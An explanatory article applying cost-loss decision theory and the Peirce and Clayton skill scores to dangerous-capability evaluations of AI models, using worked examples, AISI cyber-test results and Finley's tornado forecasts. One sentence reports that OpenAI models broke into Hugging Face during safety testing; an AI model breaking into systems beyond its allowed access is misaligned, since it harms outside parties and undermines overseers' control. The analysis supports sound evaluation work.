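# Who gains from acting on dangerous-capability evaluations: cost-loss models, Clayton's skill score and deployers with differing costs

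## The deployment decision and the four possible outcomes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or with making a weapon. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests, usually before a model's release. The deployer, whoever decides whether and how people can use the model, then has to act on the result. The deployer may be the model's developer, a publisher of open weights (model files that anyone can download), a company that builds the model into its products, or a public body. It can deploy the model as it is or pay for some kind of protection first.

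Because tests are sometimes wrong and protection usually costs something, a test result that saves one deployer a lot can be useless to another. Protection may be so cheap for the second deployer that it would protect anyway, or so expensive that no flag from a test of this quality would justify it. The cost-loss model is a simple decision-theory method for finding which deployers gain. It needs two error rates, a prior probability and the ratio of two costs.

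The model comes from weather forecasting, though its arithmetic is not specific to weather. A road authority that hears a forecast of ice must decide whether to pay for gritting, knowing that the forecast may be wrong, and forecasters wanted to know what their forecasts were worth to people in that position. In *Predictability and economic value*, written at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson traces the idea to a 1922 work by Anders Ångström. He cites a 1966 paper by Allan Murphy for the result that a standard score for probability forecasts equals their total value to a population of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. He also takes a real example from a 1977 paper by Murphy, in which protection cost orchard owners between 2 and 5 per cent of the loss at stake.

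### From a score to a flag or a pass

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent evaluation of this kind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, set three OpenAI models loose on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review and in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results concern what the models can do and not what the public versions will agree to do. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. (A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.)

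Someone has to set a threshold before a score like this can be used in a yes-or-no decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends working backwards from the decision. Evaluators first settle who will use the result and for what, then describe the threat, identify the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and finally fix the level at which a capability counts as dangerous. The paper recommends agreeing on that level before anyone runs the test, because disagreement about it afterwards does far more damage. A model that reaches the level gets a flag, meaning that the dangerous capability is present, while a model that falls short gets a pass, meaning only that the testers did not find it. AISI stressed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, that its results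 show the models' minimum capabilities and not their upper limits.

The pass mark is the score at which a result becomes a flag, so reaching it is a bad result. On Zero Energy its exact position hardly matters, since any pass mark between zero and 100 per cent separates the two Astra models from Sol. For most scores it matters more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates on security challenges of several difficulties, and on those labelled Hard, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 17 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 39 per cent. A pass mark of 15 per cent would flag both models, 30 per cent would flag only Astra, and 50 per cent would flag neither.

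Developers often write their thresholds in words. Under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for severe risks, OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. That definition includes no benchmark score, so people have to judge whether a model's scores show that it meets the definition. While testing Astra before release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. If a deployer protects because of such a statement, the statement serves as a flag in the decision. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated without qualification that Astra met the threshold.

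An AI model usually receives several evaluation results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for the High and Critical levels of biological capability. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's conclusions that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not as having reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The cost-loss model applies to one threshold at a time. In it, "the test" means the whole procedure that leads to the flag or the pass, including the tasks, the scoring and the experts who read the scores.

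A deployer also has to define what the flag is supposed to detect. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) described evaluations at Google DeepMind that should trigger early enough for the company to put safeguards in place before a capability becomes critical. If such an evaluation flags a model that is nearly dangerous, the flag is a false alarm if "capability present" means "critical now", but correct if it means "close enough that work on safeguards should start". The deployer has to keep to one meaning, because otherwise the error rates defined below have no fixed value.

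### Two states, two actions, three expenses

The AI model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it, and the deployer either protects against it or does not. The cost-loss model assigns an expense to each of the four combinations.

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer protects | C | C |
| Deployer does not protect | L | 0 |

C is the protection cost, everything the deployer gives up by protecting. L is the expected loss if the deployer releases a model with the capability without protection. The zero in the corner is the best case, a harmless model in full use. The other expenses, including C, are measured relative to that case, so the zero does not mean that deploying a harmless model brings no benefit.

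Protection can take many forms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pausing internal training, holding back a finished model (GPT-6.1 Astra), running models in sandboxes without internet access, monitoring what they do, and requiring a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and the delay is part of C, as are the engineers' salaries. Restricting access is a milder form. According to passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group it had approved separately. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 to the public with the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5. A company that uses someone else's model might protect itself by keeping the model away from its internal systems.

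The table simplifies by assuming that protection has the same cost, C, whether or not the capability turns out to be present. It also assumes that protection removes the loss entirely, although many real safeguards remove only part of it.

### Why the loss is already an average

The road authority is unsure whether there will be ice, whereas the deployer in the table is unsure whether the model has the capability. A model can have the capability without it ever leading to harm.

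A lot can stand between a dangerous capability and actual harm. In the Zero Energy report, as Mathur quotes it, AISI pointed out that an attacker would still have to gain initial access to a real network and then evade or outpace its defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a similar caution from Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The gap is probably wider in biology, where an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people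 who had only the internet. It also describes a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. The newer models of 2026 may do better, but carrying out a protocol will still require more than writing one.

The cost-loss model puts all of this inside L. In the simplest case

$$L = p \times D,$$

where p is the probability that severe harm follows when a deployer releases a capable model without protection, and D is the size of that harm. With several possible harms, L is the sum of such products. Take L = 100, in whatever unit the deployer also uses for C. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a harm of size 10,000 gives that figure, and so does an even chance of a harm of size 200. The arithmetic treats the two alike. D should include only the harm that the model adds to what attackers could already do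 with other tools, which is also the quantity that CSIS wants evaluations to measure.

A deployer who thinks misuse is unlikely should lower L and leave the probability of the capability unchanged, because lowering both counts the same belief twice. If a deployer releases a flagged model without protection and nobody misuses it, the flag may still have been correct, because the test is judged by whether the model has the capability. A year without misuse is therefore weak evidence of a false alarm.

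### Results against the truth

A model either has the dangerous capability or doesn't, and the test either flags it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each of 1,000 models has a 0.1 probability of having the capability, and the test flags 80 per cent of the models that have it and 20 per cent of those that don't. The expected counts are as follows.

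| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80 hits | 180 false alarms | 260 |
| Pass | 20 misses | 720 correct passes | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Imagining 1,000 comparable frontier models turns the probabilities into whole numbers. No deployer will ever face that many, but the same proportions describe a deployer's uncertainty about a single model.

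Three quantities describe the table completely. The base rate, s, is the probability before the test that a model has the capability, here 100/1,000 = 0.1. The hit rate, H, is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, 80/100 = 0.8, which leaves a miss rate, 1 − H, of 0.2. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless models that the test flags, 180/900 = 0.2. In general the four cells hold these shares of all models:

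- hits: sH
- misses: s(1 − H)
- false alarms: (1 − s)F
- correct passes: (1 − s)(1 − F)

If the deployer protects after a flag but not after a pass, a hit and a false alarm each cost C, a miss costs L, and a correct pass costs nothing.

Writers use the term "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. Richardson uses it as above, dividing the false alarms by all the cases in which the event did not occur. Others divide by all the alarms, which gives the share of flagged models that were harmless. This second quantity is more safely called the false alarm ratio, and in the table it is 180/260, or about 69 per cent. Two people could therefore correctly report false alarm rates of 20 per cent and 69 per cent for the same test on the same models. The false alarm ratio also changes with the base rate, while F need not. If half of the models were dangerous, the same test would produce 400 hits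 and 100 false alarms per 1,000 models, and the ratio would drop to 20 per cent.

### Deciding without a test

Before asking what the test is worth, one has to know what the deployer would do without it. Knowing only the base rate, the deployer has no reason to treat one model differently from the next, and the choice is between always protecting and never protecting. Always protecting costs C per model. Never protecting costs nothing for a harmless model and L for a dangerous one, which averages sL. Protecting is cheaper when

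$$C < sL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \alpha = \frac{C}{L} < s.$$

The fraction α is the cost-loss ratio, and it is the only thing about the deployer that affects the choice. A small firm with C = 5 and L = 100 should make the same choice as a large one with C = 5 million and L = 100 million. The same comparison works for a probability from any source. Richardson derives the rule that a user should act when the probability of the event exceeds the user's own cost-loss ratio. A deployer with α = 0.05 should therefore protect against any event more likely than one in twenty.

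In the running case, sL is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per model. Three deployers with that same loss but different protection costs would choose as follows.

| Protection cost C | Cost-loss ratio α | Always protect, per model | Never protect, per model | Best policy without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Protect |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 30 | 0.30 | 30 | 10 | Do not protect |

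Without a test, the best policy costs the smaller of C and sL. Richardson calls this the climatological expense, since a weather user without a forecast can still look up how often it freezes in January. To be useful, a test has to reduce the expense below this figure, which can be hard for a deployer whose protection is very cheap or very expensive. Out of 1,000 models, the deployer with α = 0.05 protects against all of them and pays for protection on 900 that don't need it, while the deployer with α = 0.30 never protects and leaves 100 dangerous ones unprotected.

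## What a pass-or-fail result is worth to one deployer

A test result is worth something to a deployer only if it changes what the deployer does. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, writes that a weather forecast has value only if the user takes actions he would not otherwise have taken and is better off for them. (The EPS is the European weather centre's ensemble prediction system, which runs a forecast many times from slightly different starting points.) A pass can change what a deployer does if it would otherwise protect against every model, while a deployer that would otherwise never protect can be moved to act only by a flag.

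### The expense of four policies

To find out whether the change helps, compare the average expense per model of four policies. Always protecting costs C and never protecting costs sL, as before. If the deployer follows the test, it pays C for every hit and every false alarm, L for every miss and nothing for a correct pass. Weighting these expenses by how often each outcome occurs gives

$$E_{\text{follow}} = C\,[\,sH + (1-s)F\,] + L\,s(1-H).$$

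The fourth policy is to follow a perfect test, with H = 1 and F = 0. It costs sC, because the deployer still has to protect against the models that are dangerous.

In the running case (s = 0.1, H = 0.8, F = 0.2, L = 100), the test flags 26 per cent of all models and wrongly passes another 2 per cent, so following it costs 0.26C + 2 per model on average. The 2 is the average loss from wrongly passed models, and every deployer with L = 100 bears it, however little its protection costs.

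For a deployer with C = 10, following the test costs 4.6 per model. This is 5.4 less than the cost of either policy without a test, which is 10. With a perfect test, the cost would be 1.

A deployer with C = 1 would do better to ignore the test and always protect, which costs 1 per model. Following the test costs 2.26 per model. Over 1,000 models, following the test saves 740 on protection against the models that pass, but 20 of those are dangerous and cause losses of 2,000.

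At C = 50, following the test costs 15 per model, while never protecting costs 10. Protecting against the 260 flagged models costs 13,000 but prevents only 8,000 in losses, because 180 of them were harmless.

### Value as a share of the perfect saving

Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, assessed forecasts relative to a perfect forecast, and the same can be done for a test. The relative value V is the saving from following the test divided by the saving from following a perfect one, both measured from the best policy without a test:

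$$V = \frac{\min(C, sL) - E_{\text{follow}}}{\min(C, sL) - sC}.$$

Dividing top and bottom by L gives the formula in H, F, s and α:

$$V = \frac{\min(\alpha, s) - \alpha(1-s)F + s(1-\alpha)H - s}{\min(\alpha, s) - s\alpha}.$$

V is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for one that leaves the deployer no better off. A negative V means the deployer would have done better ignoring the test. For five deployers with L = 100, the running case gives these figures.

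| C | α | Best policy without a test | Follow the test | Follow a perfect test | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2.26 | 0.1 | −1.40 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 10 | 7.2 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −1.00 |

Plotted against α, the curve starts far below zero, crosses it just under α = 0.03 and climbs steeply to 0.6 at α = 0.1. It then falls more slowly, crosses zero again a little above α = 0.3 and keeps falling. The peak is a sharp corner because the best policy without a test switches there from always protecting to never protecting.

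V is a share of what a perfect test would save, so it can mislead about amounts. The deployer with C = 1 has the lowest V in the table but loses only 1.26 per model by following the test, while the deployer with C = 50 loses 5. V is so low at C = 1 because even a perfect test would save that deployer just 0.9. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain that V can be converted back to money by multiplying it by what a perfect forecast would save. At C = 10 that is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. At α = 0.05, V is about 0.38 for firms of any size, but a firm with L = 100 saves 1.7 per model and one with L = 100 million saves 1.7 million.

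### Why value peaks at the base rate

Richardson states that V is highest for the user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, and that its maximum is H − F, the Peirce skill score. Meteorologists also call this the Kuipers score or the true skill statistic. The proof treats cost-loss ratios below and above the base rate separately.

If α is at or below s, the deployer would otherwise always protect, min(α, s) is α, and the formula simplifies to

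$$V = (1-F) - (1-H)\,\frac{s}{1-s}\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The first term is the share of harmless models that pass, which the deployer no longer protects against needlessly. The second term subtracts the damage from misses. As α rises, (1 − α)/α falls, so less is subtracted and V rises.

If α is at or above s, the deployer would otherwise never protect, and

$$V = H - F\,\frac{1-s}{s}\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

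Now the gain comes from hits and the subtraction from false alarms. As α rises, α/(1 − α) rises too, and V falls. At α = s the fractions in each formula multiply to 1, so both formulas give H − F. V therefore rises up to α = s and falls after it, and no deployer can get more than H − F from the test. (With no misses the left side is flat, and with no false alarms the right side is, but the maximum is still H − F.)

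There is a more intuitive way to see why this one deployer cares only about the difference. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, arranges the expense of following a forecast so that the two error rates stand apart. Per model it is

$$E_{\text{follow}} = sL - s(L-C)H + (1-s)CF.$$

For C = 10 in the running case, the expense is 10 − 9H + 9F, so a rise in the hit rate H saves as much as an equal rise in the false alarm rate F adds. For C = 50 the expense is 10 − 5H + 45F, so the false alarm rate matters nine times as much as the hit rate. For C = 1 it is 10 − 9.9H + 0.9F, so the hit rate matters eleven times as much as the false alarm rate.

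The Peirce score is therefore a poor guide for deployers far from the peak. A test with H = 0.95 and F = 0.35 also scores 0.6, and for C = 10 it is worth as much as the test in the running case. But the deployer with C = 1 would now pay 0.91 by following it, slightly less than the 1 it pays for always protecting. For the deployer with C = 50, the expense would rise from 15 to 21.

The formulas also give a way to read an existing theory of dangerous-capability testing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model a series of tests ordered by the severity of the danger they can detect. They ask how far the resulting estimate falls short of the true danger, and how likely the tests are to notice that a model has crossed a threshold. They leave out the harm that would follow, so their model cannot by itself tell a deployer what a test would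 save. But the chance of noticing a crossing is a hit rate:

$$H = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right),$$

where y* is the threshold, y is the model's true level of danger and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. A hit rate of 0.8 needs an integral of about 1.6, which a model reaches either by being well past the threshold or by facing sensitive tests just above it.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a model never tests positive for a level of danger above its actual capability, so F is zero. With F = 0 and H = 0.8, V is 0.8 for every deployer with α at or above the base rate. That includes the deployer with C = 50, whose V was −1 because of false alarms. The deployer with C = 1 would still lose by following the test, because its losses come from misses.

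### Measured curves from weather forecasting

Weather centres have enough past forecasts to draw such curves from data. Richardson did so for five-day forecasts covering the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Each was a single yes-or-no forecast, like a pass-or-fail result, of whether more than 1 millimetre of rain or snow would fall in 24 hours. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 gained up to 40 per cent of what perfect forecasts would have given them, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing.

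By the proof above, a peak near 0.3 means it was wet on about three occasions in ten, and the peak's height means H − F was about 0.4. Richardson cites a cost-loss ratio of 0.03 for raisin drying. A grower with that ratio, in a place this wet, should have covered the raisins every day and ignored the forecast.

In the earlier newsletter article, Richardson compared six-day forecasts of four events, all of them unusually warm or cold air over Europe, in January and February 1998. The forecasts of all four had substantial skill by the H − F measure. Users with cost-loss ratios between 0.1 and 0.5 could benefit from the forecasts of departures of at least 4 degrees from normal. Below 0.1, only the forecasts of larger departures had value, and above about 0.6 none did, so the forecasting system's skill did not guarantee a benefit to a given user.

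These curves have the same shape for AI evaluations because the shape follows from the algebra, but their heights and positions depend on error rates and base rates that someone has to measure for each test.

### Deployers free to ignore the result

A negative V harms a deployer only if it follows the test anyway. Palmer and Richardson advise a user with a negative V to return to the policy it would follow without forecasts. The deployer with C = 1 then protects even after a pass and pays 1 per model, and the one with C = 50 releases even after a flag and pays 10. For a deployer free to ignore the result, the value of the test is V or zero, whichever is larger, so having the result never leaves it worse off on average if the result costs nothing to obtain.

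A contract, a legal rule or the company's own published policy may bind a deployer to follow the test, and the deployer can then end up worse off than if it had no test. In the running case, being bound costs 1.26 per model for the deployer with C = 1 and 5 per model for the one with C = 50. Such rules may still make sense when other people bear part of the loss, because L here counts only the deployer's own share.

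A deployer's loss depends on which result is binding. If a rule requires protection after a flag but leaves the deployer free to choose after a pass, the deployer with C = 1 loses nothing, since it can still protect in every case. The deployer with C = 50 still loses the full 5, because all of its loss comes from having to act on flags.

Even a free deployer can lose if it is wrong about the test. With C = 5 and a hit rate of 0.8, following the test costs 3.3, against 5 for always protecting, so following is clearly right. If the hit rate is really 0.6, following costs 5.2, and always protecting would have been slightly better. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, similarly warns that users who choose a decision threshold from past forecasts may get less than the potential value if conditions change or the sample was too small. Both problems seem likely for AI evaluations,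 because each new model differs from earlier ones and there are few models.

### The price of running the test

So far we have assumed that the result is free. If the deployer has to pay for the test, V alone is not enough, and it should compare the price with the money it saves. The deployer with C = 10 saves 5.4 per model, so it should pay at most that much. The limit is lower for every other deployer with L = 100. It is 2.8 at C = 20, 1.7 at C = 5 and 0.2 at C = 30, where almost any price is too high.

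If the test's price is k, a deployer with C up to 10 gains from buying it when 0.74C − 2 is greater than k, and one with C of 10 or more gains when 8 − 0.26C is greater than k. As the price rises, the range of C for which the test is worth buying narrows at both ends.

| Price of the test | Protection costs for which it pays (L = 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 to 30.8 |
| 1 | 4.1 to 26.9 |
| 3 | 6.8 to 19.2 |
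| 5 | 9.5 to 11.5 |
| 5.4 | break-even at 10 only |

Medicine has a version of this result. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) holds the costs fixed, varies the probability of disease and derives two threshold probabilities. The physician should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between them. For the deployer with C = 10 and a test that costs 1, the thresholds are base rates of about 4 and 27 per cent.

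The physician's calculation includes the risks of the diagnostic test itself, and an AI evaluation can carry such risks too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. The expected harm from such accidents belongs in k, along with computing, staff and any delay to the release.

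Computing alone can be cheap. AISI reports that one run of a cyber task, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), costs about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But an evaluation needs many runs. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a public leaderboard for AI agents spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, and running one frontier model through a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829. These are general benchmarks, not tests for dangerous capabilities. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

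Whether such prices matter depends on how much the deployer stands to lose. If one unit in the running case is a million dollars, L is $100 million and the deployer with C = 10 could pay up to $5.4 million per model. Almost every deployer who would gain from a free test would then still gain from one costing $40,000. If one unit is a thousand dollars, as it might be for a small company worried only about its own systems, the limit is $5,400. A test of the same quality at $2,829 would be worth buying only for companies whose protection costs between about $6,500 and $19,900. A small company therefore has good reason to wait for someone else to run the test and publish the result.

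A cheaper test can also be less accurate. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised models' success rates by about the same amount, so if an evaluator stops early, a dangerous model may score below the pass mark. For the deployer with C = 10, raising the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.9 without more false alarms is worth 0.9 per model, so a larger budget that achieves this is worth buying if it adds less than that to the price of testing each model.

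## Which deployers gain: the range measured by Clayton's score

When the test in the running case is free, a deployer with L = 100 gains from following it if protection costs between about 2.7 and 30.8. These limits are L times the probability that a model is dangerous, which is 2.7 per cent if it passes and 30.8 per cent if it is flagged.

### The two break-even points

For a deployer that would otherwise always protect, only a pass makes a difference. Out of 1,000 models, 740 pass and 20 of those are dangerous, so the deployer saves 740C on protection and loses 20L. It comes out ahead if

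$$\alpha = \frac{C}{L} > \frac{20}{740} \approx 0.027.$$

A deployer that would otherwise never protect changes its behaviour only after a flag. There are 260 flags, and 80 of those models are dangerous. The deployer pays 260C and avoids losses of 80L, so it comes out ahead if

$$\alpha < \frac{80}{260} \approx 0.308.$$

In general, following the test beats both policies when

$$\frac{s(1-H)}{s(1-H)+(1-s)(1-F)} \;<\; \alpha \;<\; \frac{sH}{sH+(1-s)F}.$$

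The left side is the probability of danger after a pass, and the right side is the probability of danger after a flag. If H is greater than F, the base rate lies between them, because it is their average, weighted by how often the test passes and flags models (0.74 × 0.027 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.1). So even a poor test benefits deployers within some range of cost-loss ratios, although the range may be tiny. If H equals F, both ends of the range equal the base rate and no deployer gains.

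A result helps a deployer only if it moves the probability of danger across the deployer's cost-loss ratio, α. A pass lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.027, a drop that crosses α = 0.05 but does not reach α = 0.01. A flag raises the probability, but not to α = 0.5.

*Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* (Briggs and Ruppert, 2004) derives the upper condition for any yes-or-no prediction, with medical diagnosis as its main example. It also builds a significance test on that condition, which needs only the cases in which the prediction was "yes". A deployer whose default is not to protect can therefore judge an evaluation by the share of flagged models that turned out to be dangerous, without knowing the miss rate. By the same reasoning, a deployer whose default is to protect needs to know only what share of the models that passed turned out to be dangerous.

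### The width of the range

In the running case the range is 0.308 − 0.027 = 0.28 wide. Meteorologists call this difference the Clayton skill score, after H. H. Clayton, who described it in 1934. Richardson cites a 2002 paper by Wandishin and Brooks for the score's link to economic value.

With a hits, b false alarms, c misses and d correct passes, the Clayton score and the Peirce score (H − F) are

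$$\text{Clayton} = \frac{a}{a+b}-\frac{c}{c+d} = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+b)(c+d)}, \qquad \text{Peirce} = \frac{a}{a+c}-\frac{b}{b+d} = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+c)(b+d)}.$$

Peirce's score and Clayton's score have the same numerator. Peirce's is the fraction of dangerous models that the test flags minus the fraction of harmless models that it flags, while Clayton's is the fraction of flagged models that are dangerous minus the fraction of passed models that are dangerous. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, works out what the Peirce score would become if someone swapped the files of forecasts and observations, and the result is the formula for Clayton's score.

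Clayton's comparison is closer to the deployer's situation, since a deployer knows the test result but not whether the model is dangerous. In the running case, Clayton's score is 0.28 and the other score is 0.60, because the test flags 26 per cent of models when only 10 per cent are dangerous. The scores would be equal if the test flagged as many models as are dangerous. Clayton's score also depends on the base rate, so it isn't a property of the test alone.

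### Finley's tornado forecasts

People have argued over how to score yes-or-no forecasts since 1884, when John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Service reported on his tornado forecasts. Twice a day he had forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson gives the counts from these forecasts.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
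| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley claimed that 96.6 per cent of his forecasts were correct. Gilbert objected in the same year that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2 per cent of the time. Peirce then proposed H − F as a better measure, and it gives Finley 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52. Clayton's score for the same table is 0.280 − 0.0085 = 0.27.

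Gilbert's objection holds for some users but not others. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Compared with a perfect forecast, a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs an extra L − C. These are equal only if C is half of L, so accuracy is the right measure for a user with α = 0.5. That user should have ignored Finley's forecasts, because the probability of a tornado was only 0.28 even when he forecast one. A user with α = 0.02, close to the base rate of 1.8 per cent, would have saved about half as much by using his forecasts as by using perfect ones.

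The test in the running case has the same apparent defect. It classifies 80 per cent of models correctly, while a "test" that passed everything would be correct for 90 per cent. Anyone who judged it by accuracy would reject it, although it gives the deployer with C = 10 a saving 60 per cent as large as a perfect test would. This mistake is still easy to make. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure, reported in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers.

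Stephenson also adjusts Finley's forecasts in a way that distinguishes the three measures. Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported, so Stephenson changes a random 49 per cent of the tornado forecasts to forecasts of no tornado. This gives 14 hits, 37 false alarms, 37 misses and 2,715 correct negatives.

| | Running case | Finley | Finley, half the warnings dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
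| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.966 | 0.974 |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 0.90 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Peirce score | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Clayton score | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Range of beneficiaries | 0.027 to 0.308 | 0.009 to 0.280 | 0.013 to 0.275 |

Tossing the coin adds no information, but it raises accuracy. The Peirce score falls by half, so a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate gains half as much from the forecasts. The Clayton score barely changes. A tornado forecast kept after the coin toss is as likely to be right as before, so the upper end of the range stays at 0.28 (apart from rounding), and the lower end was so close to zero that a few more misses hardly change it.

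Stephenson concludes that Finley's forecasts had real skill, but adds that this doesn't imply any value to any user. In the cost-loss model, skill does imply that users with cost-loss ratios between 0.009 and 0.28 would have gained, but perhaps there were no such users. Finley's regions were large, and a tornado somewhere in a region would miss almost every house in it. The expected loss for one household was therefore small even on a day with a tornado, and the trouble of preparing may well have exceeded 28 per cent of that loss.

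The upper limit is also uncertain because it is estimated from only 100 tornado forecasts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.37. Evaluators of AI models will rarely have as many as 100 flags, so their estimates of the limit will usually be even less certain.

### What the width leaves out

As the coin toss showed, two tests can have nearly the same Clayton score even when one gives its beneficiaries twice as much as the other. The score also doesn't show where the range lies. Finley's range is slightly narrower than the running case's, but it includes a user with α = 0.015, whom the wider range leaves out.

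Current weather forecasts provide a measured example. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) gives value curves for one-day forecasts of unusually strong wind. The single forecast has value for cost-loss ratios from 0.08 to 0.28, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25. The widths are 0.20 and 0.21, practically the same, but a user with a ratio of 0.05 gains only from the ensemble and one with 0.27 only from the single forecast. The highest value is 0.23 for the single forecast and 0.34 for the ensemble. (Each user of the ensemble can choose the probability at which to act, so the ensemble's width is not the Clayton score of one yes-or-no test.)

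Users with very low cost-loss ratios are hard to help, even with modern methods. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the models gave little or no value to users with ratios below 0.01 when forecasting precipitation, wind speed and a standard measure of pressure patterns. Such users protect unless the forecast probability of the event is extremely low, and few forecasts can reliably give probabilities that low.

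Clayton's score also doesn't measure how many deployers are inside the range. A score of 0.28 would mean that 28 per cent of deployers gain if their cost-loss ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1, with as many deployers between 0.8 and 0.9 as between 0 and 0.1. Richardson thinks low ratios are more likely than high ones on general economic grounds, and the few real cases he lists agree with this, including 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. *GenCast* (2023), the paper that introduced an AI weather model of that name, similarly treats ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather.

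### Adding up under an even spread

The even spread is still a useful starting point because it gives the total value a simple form. For deployers with L = 100 who are free to ignore the test, a graph of the money saved per model against C is a triangle. The saving is zero up to C = 2.7, rises in a straight line to 5.4 at C = 10, and falls in a straight line back to zero at C = 30.8. A perfect test gives a larger triangle, which starts at C = 0, peaks at a saving of 9 and ends at C = 100.

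The ratio of the small triangle's base to the large one's is the Clayton score, 0.28, and the ratio of their heights is the Peirce score, 0.6. The small triangle's area is therefore 0.28 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17 times the large one's, so an evenly spread population saves 17 per cent of what it would save with a perfect test. For Finley's forecasts, the product of the two scores is 0.14. This product is also the squared correlation between result and truth, a measure that Stephenson traces to an 1885 paper by Doolittle.

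These totals assume that deployers outside the range ignore the test. If everyone in the evenly spread population had to follow it, they would lose 5.5 per model on average, because more than two thirds of them have protection costs above 30.8.

Forecasts that give a probability have a similar total. Let x be the forecast probability of danger, and let each user protect if x exceeds their own α. If the danger is real, the users with α above x are unprotected, and each pays L − C more than a user with perfect foresight. If it isn't, the users with α below x have each wasted C. With L = 1 and an even spread, the extra expense over all users is

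$$\int_x^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{(1-x)^2}{2} \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^x \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

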